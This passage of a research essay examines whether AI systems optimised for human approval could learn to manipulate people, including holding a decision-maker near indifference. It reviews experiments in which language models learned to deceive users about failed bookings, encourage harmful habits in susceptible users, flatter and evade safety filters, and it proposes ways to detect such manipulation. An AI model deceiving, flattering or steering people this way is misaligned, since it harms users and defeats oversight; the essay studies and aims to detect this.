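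It is hard to fix this by choosing a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
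| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with their natural development left unchanged | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the future ignored | Still rewards influence that pays immediately |
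| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers correct | Needs a value judgment, and can still lead the person away from that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, none of whom may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on ratings to the final-reward objective, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. With that objective, manipulating Bob earns the AI more reward even over a single step.

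The set-ups below differ in how far a system's influence and its reward extend.

| Set-up | Can today's act change tomorrow's judge? | Does the later reward reach back to the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single answers | Hardly ever | No |
| Reinforcement learning over long conversations | Yes, within the conversation | Yes, up to the training horizon |
| Repeated retraining on user feedback | Yes, across versions of the model | Usually not |
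| A capable model that reasons about later approval | Yes, if it deals with the same person again | It doesn't need to, because the model can predict the benefit |

### Ratings of single answers

While a language model trains on ratings of single answers, the reward model that scores them stays fixed, so one answer can't make its judgment of the next less decisive. People may compare new answers in a later round, but the language model generally has no information about who they will be. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that models can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas they can tailor tricks to individual users when trained on those users' feedback.

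Flattery is one such trick. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a mistaken belief, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. For weak optimization, their result amounts to

change in agreement ≈ strength of optimization × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones. If raters tend to favour agreement, the gap can be positive, in which case training makes the model more agreeable. A model already sure of its answer, with p near 0 or 1, hardly changes.

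For each of a set of factual questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. The gap was positive, meaning agreement scored higher, on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so optimizing for approval doesn't always lead to flattery.

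Something similar probably happened with the flattering model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company believes its changes weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the model anyway.

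Flattery usually works against holding. A manager at 70 who hears that the new carrier is a fine choice will move further from 50. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, suggest an exception. They model an adviser that cares about accuracy and about how well off the listener feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the listener would like to believe. The distortion matters most when the listener's wishes and beliefs conflict. If a manager hopes the new carrier is better but suspects it isn't, such advice might move the manager toward indifference, even though the adviser gains nothing from the manager's indecision.

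### Reinforcement learning over long conversations

Some researchers see the short horizon of current training as the main problem. *Position* (2026) argues that this training favours whatever feels supportive in the moment, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that existing reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences. That is no longer true of every system. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue agent trained using predictions of several user behaviours over several future periods. The agent significantly improved long-term user retention in a live test.

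Here the reward covers much more than a single answer, so the agent could in principle learn to say something today because of how the user will behave later. But retention always raises the agent's score, so the agent gains nothing from keeping a user undecided. Zhu and colleagues also warn that optimizing long-term outcomes directly is often ineffective and prone to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its developers didn't intend.

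Williams and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on what such training can teach. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

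| Setting | Model turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful habits that the user wanted to keep |
| Booking tickets | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

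These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and problematic behaviour also rose in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded bad advice. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while treating everyone else appropriately. At first, the users' profiles suggested who was gullible. The researchers then replaced that clue with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the susceptible users faster. In a third version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others.

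A model that can learn whom to flatter might also learn to recognize who is wavering, which the holding strategy requires. But these settings didn't reward the model for keeping people undecided. In the advice setting, users started out unsure whether to take up a habit such as gambling or smoking. They gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead, so the model learned to push undecided users to do so.

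The booking model came closer to keeping people undecided. It sometimes cast doubt on the trip, perhaps by mentioning the weather, to avoid a bad rating for a booking that was bound to fail. It never stood to gain from the user deciding to travel after all. Cursor's Composer asked questions to put off risky edits for a similar reason.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by using GPT-4o-mini to filter bad conversations out of the training data. They tested four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that trained the model against rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't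 see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Mixing in standard safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Such a filter would probably be worse at catching the holding strategy. Discouraging someone from a trip is visible in one conversation, whereas a complaint about invoices one week and a favourable review the next might each pass as useful information.

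The experiments provide less evidence about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable, so they concluded that their method didn't optimize well enough at that length. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

Later work has found similar side effects in a competitive setting. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that most members of a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the tenth comparison, the other model's posts contained disinformation less often.

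El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same margin as with the simulated audience. But each message stood alone and had a single aim, so the training did not reward either model for preparing an audience to change its mind later.

Simulated users may be less reliable stand-ins for real people in long conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that they were more sycophantic and more like one another than real people were, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. An experiment on holding judgment near indifference would depend on those later turns.

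### Repeated retraining on user feedback

When a company retrains a model on its users' reactions, the users remember earlier conversations even if the new version doesn't. Suppose one version of the delivery assistant raises a doubt in a March email, and the next version gets the manager's signature in April. Training on the April conversation reinforces what the assistant wrote that month. Training gives the March email credit only if the developer uses the whole history or predicts later outcomes, as Zhu and colleagues do. Choosing between versions by their long-term results can also give it credit, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments with competing copies suggest.

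Retraining can still change models and their users together, even if no version of the model plans it. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback. In each pair, one model learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two then chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new, politically divisive questions, depending on the model family.

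An earlier experiment had found that people's politics helped predict which AI system they chose. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two findings in a simulation in which models attracted politically different audiences, learned from them, and grew further apart. In a smaller test, the researchers gave both models feedback from the whole population, and the share of answers on which they differed fell from 32% to 4%.

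This process could divide the public without making anyone undecided, because each model adapts to people who already lean toward it. The electorate might end up evenly split, but no model would have learned to tip it either way.

Retraining does not necessarily correct a preference shift either. In Carroll and colleagues' example, if a developer asks Bob for his preferences again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, so the updated reward model can preserve the influence of the previous one. An undecided person would be less likely to entrench that influence, because their ratings would not firmly favor either side.

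### A model that reasons its way to the strategy

A capable model might adopt the holding strategy without ever being rewarded for it. It would need a goal that depends on someone's later approval, a reason to expect to deal with that person again, and enough understanding of people to predict how raising a doubt now would affect that person. The delivery assistant could have all of these, and its training data probably contain many accounts of people keeping their options open.

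It is uncertain what goal this training would produce. A model trained on ratings of single answers might come to value being helpful, getting a good rating for the current answer, or having people's approval in general. All three goals could produce the same answers during training, but only the last would give the model a reason to influence people's future judgments. An agent that a company instructs to pursue a long-term result also has that reason, even if its training never involved long-term results.

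Williams and colleagues let their trained therapy model write private notes before it answered, to see how it reasoned. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it proposed manipulating or deceiving users for their own benefit. Training had not included such notes, so the rewards for answers had changed the model's reasoning indirectly. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not match the process that produces an answer. The notes also concerned how to handle the current user, not how to influence a later decision.

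### A small case that a standard method can solve

A simplified version of Kunievsky's problem with one persuader makes it easier to settle whether reward alone can teach the strategy. In this version, support for policy 1 takes only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the earlier numbers stay the same: H = 1, c(x) = 10x², β = 0.9 and π = 0.5. With two possible states of the world, the persuader can face 22 situations and choose among 11 new levels of support in each, so it has 242 combinations to learn about.

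Q-learning, which Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their simulated recommender, updates its estimate Q of a combination's long-run value after every try:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α × [r + β × max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here x is the situation, a the chosen level of support, r the reward minus the cost of persuasion, and x′ the next situation. The maximum is over the choices a′ available in x′, and α sets how far each try moves the estimate. According to a standard theorem, the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every combination of x and a and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The learner doesn't need to know the cost function or the chance that the state will change.

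Solving the problem exactly shows what the learner would end up doing.

| Current support for policy 1 | New support if the state is 1 | New support if the state is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, the persuader reduces any majority above 60%, even though it already has the majority it needs. It stops at 60% because another full step would slightly lower its net reward. Reward alone can therefore teach a form of the holding strategy, at least in this environment.

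The advantage of preparing is small, however. A learner that ignored the future would leave support at 0.70 until the state changed, then move it to 0.50 to win that day's policy. Its long-run value from state 1 would be 9.67, about 1.5% less than the 9.82 for the learner that prepares.

Learning this also takes many tries. If the persuader chose at random, it would need about 24,000 periods to try each combination 100 times on average. With a single manager making one decision a month, that would take about 2,000 years. Noise would increase the number of tries needed. Delaying the move from 0.70 to 0.60 by one period lowers the payoff by only 0.08. If chance variation in the results had a standard deviation of 1, the full value of a verdict, a learner would need to try each option about 1,250 times before that difference reached twice its standard error.

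Training on real people lacks several other features of this environment. The simulated persuader knows the exact level of support and can set it to any level in one move, whereas a language model must infer a manager's leaning from a few emails and may fail to change it. The persuader also faces the same public repeatedly, and gains sometimes from a yes and sometimes from a no. Most training on approval rewards only a yes, and episodes often end before the person can decide again.

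Language models do have a large advantage over the simulated persuader, because they can apply what they learn in one situation to others, while the persuader learns about every combination separately. Williams and colleagues' model almost never saw the same opening situation twice, yet it picked up habits that carried over to new users. A model might likewise combine what it learns about wavering from thousands of managers. It also wouldn't have to discover the whole strategy all at once, since even a single step from 0.70 to 0.60 helps in the small problem.

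Researchers could test this by changing the advice setting so that a random event late in a longer conversation determines whether a yes or a no earns the high rating. If training taught the model to keep users near indifference, then before the event it would raise doubts with users who were settling on an answer, and it would wait until after the event to argue for one side.

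## Are undecided people easier to move, and can they be kept undecided?

An experiment with simulated users could show whether a model learns to keep people undecided. The strategy would work on real people only if undecided people are easier to sway than decided ones and stay undecided until the system needs their judgment.

A standard description of choice makes the first condition look obvious. The logistic choice curve gives the chance of a yes as

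P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the log-odds of a yes, the natural logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Suppose a message adds or subtracts one unit of x.

| Chance of a yes now | After one unit toward yes | After one unit toward no | Units needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 0 |
| 70% | 86% | 46% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 96% | 77% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% | 4.6 |

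The same message raises the chance of approving by 23 percentage points for a person who starts at 50%, but by only 6 points for a person who starts at 90%. Bringing the second person down to 50% takes more than two equally strong messages against approving.

This is partly arithmetic, because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, so any curve of this kind must flatten near its ends. The calculation also assumes that a message shifts every reader's log-odds by the same amount, so we can't tell from the curve whether undecided people differ psychologically from people who have made up their minds in how they respond to an argument.

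### Weak opinions and mixed feelings

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. On average, people moved 15 points toward the AI's side on factual claims and 11 points on opinions. They moved further when they started within 25 points of the midpoint, and people with weaker initial beliefs were more likely to change sides.

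The changes of side are again partly arithmetic, since someone at 55 is closer to the midpoint than someone at 95. The larger shifts among people with weak opinions are better evidence that such opinions are easier to change, although people who already agreed strongly with the AI had little room to move further.

Undecided people were also harder to steer in the intended direction. In about 10% of trials, participants misread which side the AI was on, and in 19% they moved away from the side it had taken. Both were more common among people with weak initial beliefs. An assistant that relied on one well-chosen email to sway the manager might therefore move them the wrong way.

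Keeping people undecided also requires being able to move them in both directions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer made the AI more persuasive only when people were already very confident. With less confident people, it was apparently about equally persuasive on either side.

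Bad advice didn't always reduce the AI's influence. When participants never learned the correct answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they got feedback after each conversation, they trusted the AI that was always wrong 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67%. A manager who never finds out which of the assistant's warnings were justified may keep listening to them.

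A person at the midpoint of a scale from negative to positive may have no strong feelings or strong feelings on both sides. Psychologists call the second state ambivalence. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* explains that neutral and ambivalent people can look the same on such a scale, but that people take longer to evaluate things they are ambivalent about and often find the conflict unpleasant.

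A delivery assistant that alternates complaints with favourable reviews would tend to make the manager ambivalent. Psychologists use a similar method. *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship* describes an experiment in which participants read five strong arguments for an unfamiliar snack bar and either five strong arguments against it, which were meant to produce ambivalence, or five weak ones. A manager who already had a settled view would presumably be harder to make ambivalent.

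Psychologists disagree about whether ambivalent people are easier to persuade. They might accept a new argument because it resolves an uncomfortable conflict, or resist it because they have already considered both sides. Certainty may explain some of the disagreement. In three experiments, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* found that making people more certain of a one-sided attitude increased their resistance to persuasion, while making them more certain of an ambivalent attitude reduced it. An assistant might therefore make the manager easier to persuade by confirming that there are good arguments on both sides.

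Whether opinions last also seems to depend on the combination of ambivalence and certainty. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* found this for views on abortion among registered voters in Florida.

People don't always try to escape ambivalence. *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation* notes that ambivalence isn't always unpleasant and can even be desirable on controversial issues. *The Social Utility of Ambivalence* describes research by Cavazza and Butera in which ambivalent people yielded to a majority when asked directly, but not on indirect measures. This outward agreement would be enough for an assistant that needs only a person's explicit approval.

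Ambivalence can also weaken the link between what people think and what they intend to do. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* found that, among Chinese adolescents, a positive attitude to exercise predicted a later intention to exercise about 27% less strongly in those who felt more conflicted. An assistant that persuaded an ambivalent manager that a proposal was good might therefore still have trouble getting it approved.

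### Persuasion from different starting points

Experiments on AI persuasion show less clearly who is easiest to move. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the models tried to raise that rating in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

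The average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 15.2 points, and an estimated 26.5 for the most persuasive combination of model and methods. These results don't establish that firm opponents are easier to persuade than undecided people, because the overall average includes supporters, who had less room to move up, and the comparison doesn't separate people near the midpoint from everyone else.

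The forms of personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, some of which included the person's initial rating and reasons, added only about 0.4 points on average. An assistant using the holding strategy would still need to know the manager's leaning to decide which way to push.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after a single conversation with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after one with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started fairly low on the agreement scale and 3.7 points among those who started fairly high, although the second group had less room to move.

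If an AI can get almost half of its opponents to switch sides in about 15 minutes, it has less reason to keep anyone undecided in advance. But just over half stayed on their side or ended up neutral, so a system that needed one particular person's approval could still gain by keeping that person undecided beforehand.

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models encouraged participants to sign real petitions using their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

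The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

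Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did. A supporter who hasn't signed may have a firm opinion about the cause but need only a small push to sign. The easiest person for an AI to get a signature from may therefore be someone who already agrees, and moving that person back to a neutral opinion might make the signature harder to get. The experiments didn't test whether a similar conversation could talk supporters out of signing, which the holding strategy would also require.

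### Bringing people to the middle

In most of these experiments, researchers rewarded or instructed an AI to move people toward one side. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instead told a chatbot to move people to the middle.

In the first experiment, 811 Americans used a seven-point scale to give their views on US support for Ukraine. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, had each person's answer and prepared arguments for both sides. It had up to six minutes to persuade the person to choose 4, the midpoint. A control group talked to a chatbot that tried to confirm people's existing views.

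People who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended up an average of 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group did. Among them, the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while in the control group it didn't change. A difference was still detectable a month later, in a follow-up designed to look like an unrelated survey. But the vast majority of participants in both groups didn't change their answer.

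In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot also brought people closer to the middle. Human persuaders and a plain list of arguments did about as well, with no significant differences. There was no untreated control group this time, so some of the movement could have come from people answering slightly differently when asked again.

An AI can therefore move some people toward the middle without necessarily making them undecided. On the Ukraine scale, the midpoint meant keeping support at its current level, a policy someone could firmly favour. People who talked to the persuasive chatbot were only slightly less certain of their answers than the control group. Walter also found no significant effect on whether they contacted their representatives or, in the second experiment, on how much money they gave to someone with opposing views.

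Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, because the chatbot would have had to keep them there. Those are the people one would want to test the holding strategy on. The experiments also didn't test whether participants who had moved to the middle were then easy to move toward either side.

A chatbot can move people toward the midpoint without being instructed to. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, most of the AI messages shifted people's opinions 2.5 to 4 percentage points away from their starting positions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them, but rated a model that shared their view as more persuasive. In Walter's first experiment, people enjoyed and trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the one that confirmed their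 views. A system that tries to keep people undecided might lose ratings in the same way.

### How long the effect lasts

The effects of persuasion on opinion tend to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

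Fading matters a great deal when the decision is a month away. Suppose the manager's leaning drifts back toward 70, and 40% of any change remains after a month. A single early push would have to move the leaning 50 points, from 70 to 20, for it to be at 50 on the day of the decision. Under the earlier cost of 10x², with x = 0.5, that push would cost 2.5, while the verdict is worth only 1.

Frequent small pushes would score much lower on the model's cost function. If the effect fades at a steady rate, a manager held 20 points below their natural leaning drifts back about 4 points in a week, and correcting that drift scores about 0.015. These figures combine the cost function with a fading rate measured after single conversations, so the effect of repeated messages might last longer. But the assistant would have to keep sending them, unless the manager's natural leaning was already near 50.

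Other people would also influence the manager. In the experiments with expert persuaders, randomly chosen laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points on average in a single conversation. A colleague with that much influence could be enough to settle the matter for a manager at exactly 50. If unrelated conversations and events shifted the manager's leaning by a random amount each week, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a manager starting at 50 would have only a 38% chance of being within 5 points of 50 after four weeks. The assistant would have to notice these shifts and correct them.

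### What a decision leaves behind

In the warehouse example, the manager decides once. If the assistant needs the manager's approval repeatedly, each decision may make the next one harder to reverse, because choosing an option can strengthen a person's preference for it.

Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The second time, they tend to rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. On the usual interpretation, choosing between options one likes about equally creates discomfort, which people reduce by changing how they value the options (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). On this account, someone near indifference is especially likely to form a stronger preference after choosing.

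Part of this result may reflect preferences people already had before choosing. Someone who rates holidays in Greece and Portugal equally but slightly prefers Greece will probably choose Greece, and their second ratings may show the difference that the first ones missed. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that the experiment can produce a widening gap in ratings even when the choice couldn't have caused it. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warned that researchers were still publishing studies that didn't address the problem.

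Later work suggests that a real effect remains. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of studies designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people chose blindly between holiday destinations, so their existing preferences couldn't guide them. Their ratings still changed afterwards.

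The change can last for years. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* found it immediately after people chose between holiday destinations and again two and a half to three years later. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, this happened only when people made the choice themselves, not when a computer made it for them. By comparison, most of the effect of AI persuasion disappeared within ten months. The two results concern very different subjects, but they suggest that a person's view may last longer after making a decision than after hearing an argument.

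People may also infer what they prefer from what they have done. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people chose a favourite jam and researchers secretly switched it for another. Participants then gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Similarly, a manager who has just approved the new carrier might conclude from the approval that they believe in it.

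It is less clear how far this applies to decisions with real consequences. *Does choice change preferences?* points out that earlier experiments often relied on hypothetical choices, deception or unreliable measures of preference.

Even if each approval shifts a manager's leaning only slightly, repeated approvals could make it harder to bring back to the middle. Suppose the leaning starts at 50 and every yes raises it by 5 points. Returning it to 50 costs 0.025 after one yes and 0.625 after five in a row, when the leaning is 75. Kunievsky's persuader can use the option repeatedly at no cost once support reaches ½, but with people, each use may weaken it. A long run of the same verdict could become a form of lock-in that the assistant never intended.

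### How well the model's cost function fits people

The experiments with expert persuaders offer some support for Kunievsky's assumption that large shifts in opinion are disproportionately harder to produce than small ones. An AI limited to human speed and message length made about 12 factual claims per conversation and moved opinions by about 9.7 points. Without those limits, it made about 37 claims and moved opinions by about 4 points more. That works out to about 1.2 claims per point for the first 9.7 points and about 6 claims per point for the additional 4.

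This comparison is rough because the limits changed other things besides the number of claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* summarized its results with a straight line, in which each additional claim added about 0.3 points. If that rate held for any number of claims, the number needed would rise in proportion to the movement sought, and preparing early would lose its main advantage. Walter found that longer lists of arguments from the chatbot were associated with less movement toward the middle, but the chatbot may have used more arguments on people who were resisting.

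An AI can also produce claims with almost no effort, so it is more likely to exhaust the person's patience and trust than to run out of claims. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people in the condition most strongly designed to make a chatbot seem biased found it less persuasive, and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. An assistant that suddenly reversed its advice after the trial might face a similar reaction, in which case large, late pushes would use up more of the person's patience and trust. An assistant that had raised points on both sides all along might seem fairer.

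Wu and colleagues found that similar messages changed weak beliefs more than strong ones, so undecided people may be easier to tip than the model's cost function predicts. The model also treats a change of opinion and a change of verdict as the same thing, which the petition experiments contradict.

The model's least defensible assumption is that opinions stay where the persuader leaves them. It fits best when someone is already torn, has only one decision to make, and will make it soon after learning the facts. For a firm opinion that must be held at the threshold for months, the effort required would depend mainly on what it takes to keep it there.

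## How could this kind of manipulation be detected?

A manager whom an assistant keeps near indifference can look the same as one who finds the choice hard. Detecting this manipulation therefore requires estimating what the manager would have thought without the assistant. Most work on such estimates concerns recommender systems.

### Forecasting changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict, before deploying a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They train a neural network to estimate each person's next preferences from records of what existing recommenders showed people and what those people chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices and adjust the network until its estimates,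 combined with the rule, predict the recorded choices.

The network can then simulate how people would use a new recommender. It estimates a person's preferences, the recommender offers some items, the simulated person picks one, and the network adds that choice to the history it uses for the next estimate.

A forecast alone doesn't settle whether a change is harmful. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define harmful changes. They choose some "safe shifts", changes that they consider fairly trustworthy, and measure how far the recommender's effects depart from them:

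D = sum over all steps of E[x · u − x · s]

Here x describes the item the person chooses, u describes their preferences under the recommender, and s describes the preferences they would have had under a safe shift. The product of x with u or s is the item's value to someone with those preferences. D is large when people like what they see only because the recommender has changed them.

The researchers use two baselines for s. One is the person's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. The other is natural drift, ideally defined as how preferences would develop in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. The researchers approximate this with a recommender that picks items at random.

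The test used simulated users, whose true preferences could be checked. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences.

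| Recommender | Preferences users had at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one part of the circle, where they liked items that would have been worthless to them at the start. Its distance from initial preferences was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57, about twice the short-sighted recommender's 3.72.

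The penalized versions added the other two values to the training objective, with equal weight. The long-horizon recommender then lost about 30% of its engagement but had the highest sum of the three values. Since it was trained to maximize that sum, the improvement mainly shows that the recommender could learn to avoid the shifts once someone measured them.

These results assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the network's simulations instead, the penalized version still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly but overestimated the worse one's sum at 7.17. Real people would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world. The researchers had also deliberately built a setting in which manipulation was advantageous.

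### Baselines that miss indecision

The first baseline would not flag an assistant that stops people from making up their minds. Suppose the manager starts at 50 and would have settled at 80 without the assistant. If the assistant keeps the manager at 50, the distance from initial preferences is zero. A neutral adviser who let the manager settle at 80 would look more suspicious. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimizing this distance would produce a system that actively keeps preferences static.

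Natural drift is a better baseline here, because a manager at 50 would stand out against a forecast of 80. But the formula can still miss the holding strategy when nobody can predict which way a person would have gone. Suppose a preference is a number from −1 (a firm no) to +1 (a firm yes), and an undecided person is equally likely to settle at −0.6 or +0.6. Those outcomes average zero, the same as the preference of someone held in the middle. D depends only on the average safe preference, so it is zero as well. This example applies the formula but isn't in the paper. Measuring how far each person ends up from the middle would reveal the difference.

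It is also unclear what natural drift means for a warehouse manager. A random recommender is at least a meaningful baseline for a feed, but random emails about carriers would not realistically represent the manager's work without the assistant. The baseline could instead be a silent assistant, an assistant that answers only when the manager asks, or last year's software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out the same difficulty for feeds in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The absence of a recommender could mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

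### Asking the same question twice

Even with a good comparison group, comparing average approval rates can fail to detect this manipulation. In an invented example, without the system, 40% of people settle on a view that gives them a 0.2 chance of approving a request, 20% stay at 0.5, and 40% settle at 0.8. With the system, everyone stays at 0.5. The average chance of approval is 0.5 in both cases.

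If researchers ask each person one yes-or-no question, half of each group says yes, and no number of participants will reveal a difference. If they ask the same question again later, a person whose chance of approving is p repeats the first answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Researchers could ask each person to make the same decision twice and measure how often the answers match. If the two answers are independent, the chance of a match is 0.68 for people whose probability of approving is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.5 for people at 0.5. Researchers could also give everyone the same small argument for approving. An argument that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes raises approval by 8.9 percentage points in the group left alone and by 12.2 points in the group the system holds at 0.5.

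| Measurement | Left alone | Held at 0.5 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 50% say yes | 50% say yes | No number is enough |
| The same question twice | 64.4% repeat their answer | 50% repeat their answer | About 180 |
| One question after a standard nudge | 58.9% say yes | 62.2% say yes | About 3,260 |

The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the nudge takes so many people because it moves settled people too. If the researchers didn't already know that both groups started at 50%, they would need even more people, about 6,700 in each of four groups, because they would have to split each group into people who get the nudge and people who don't.

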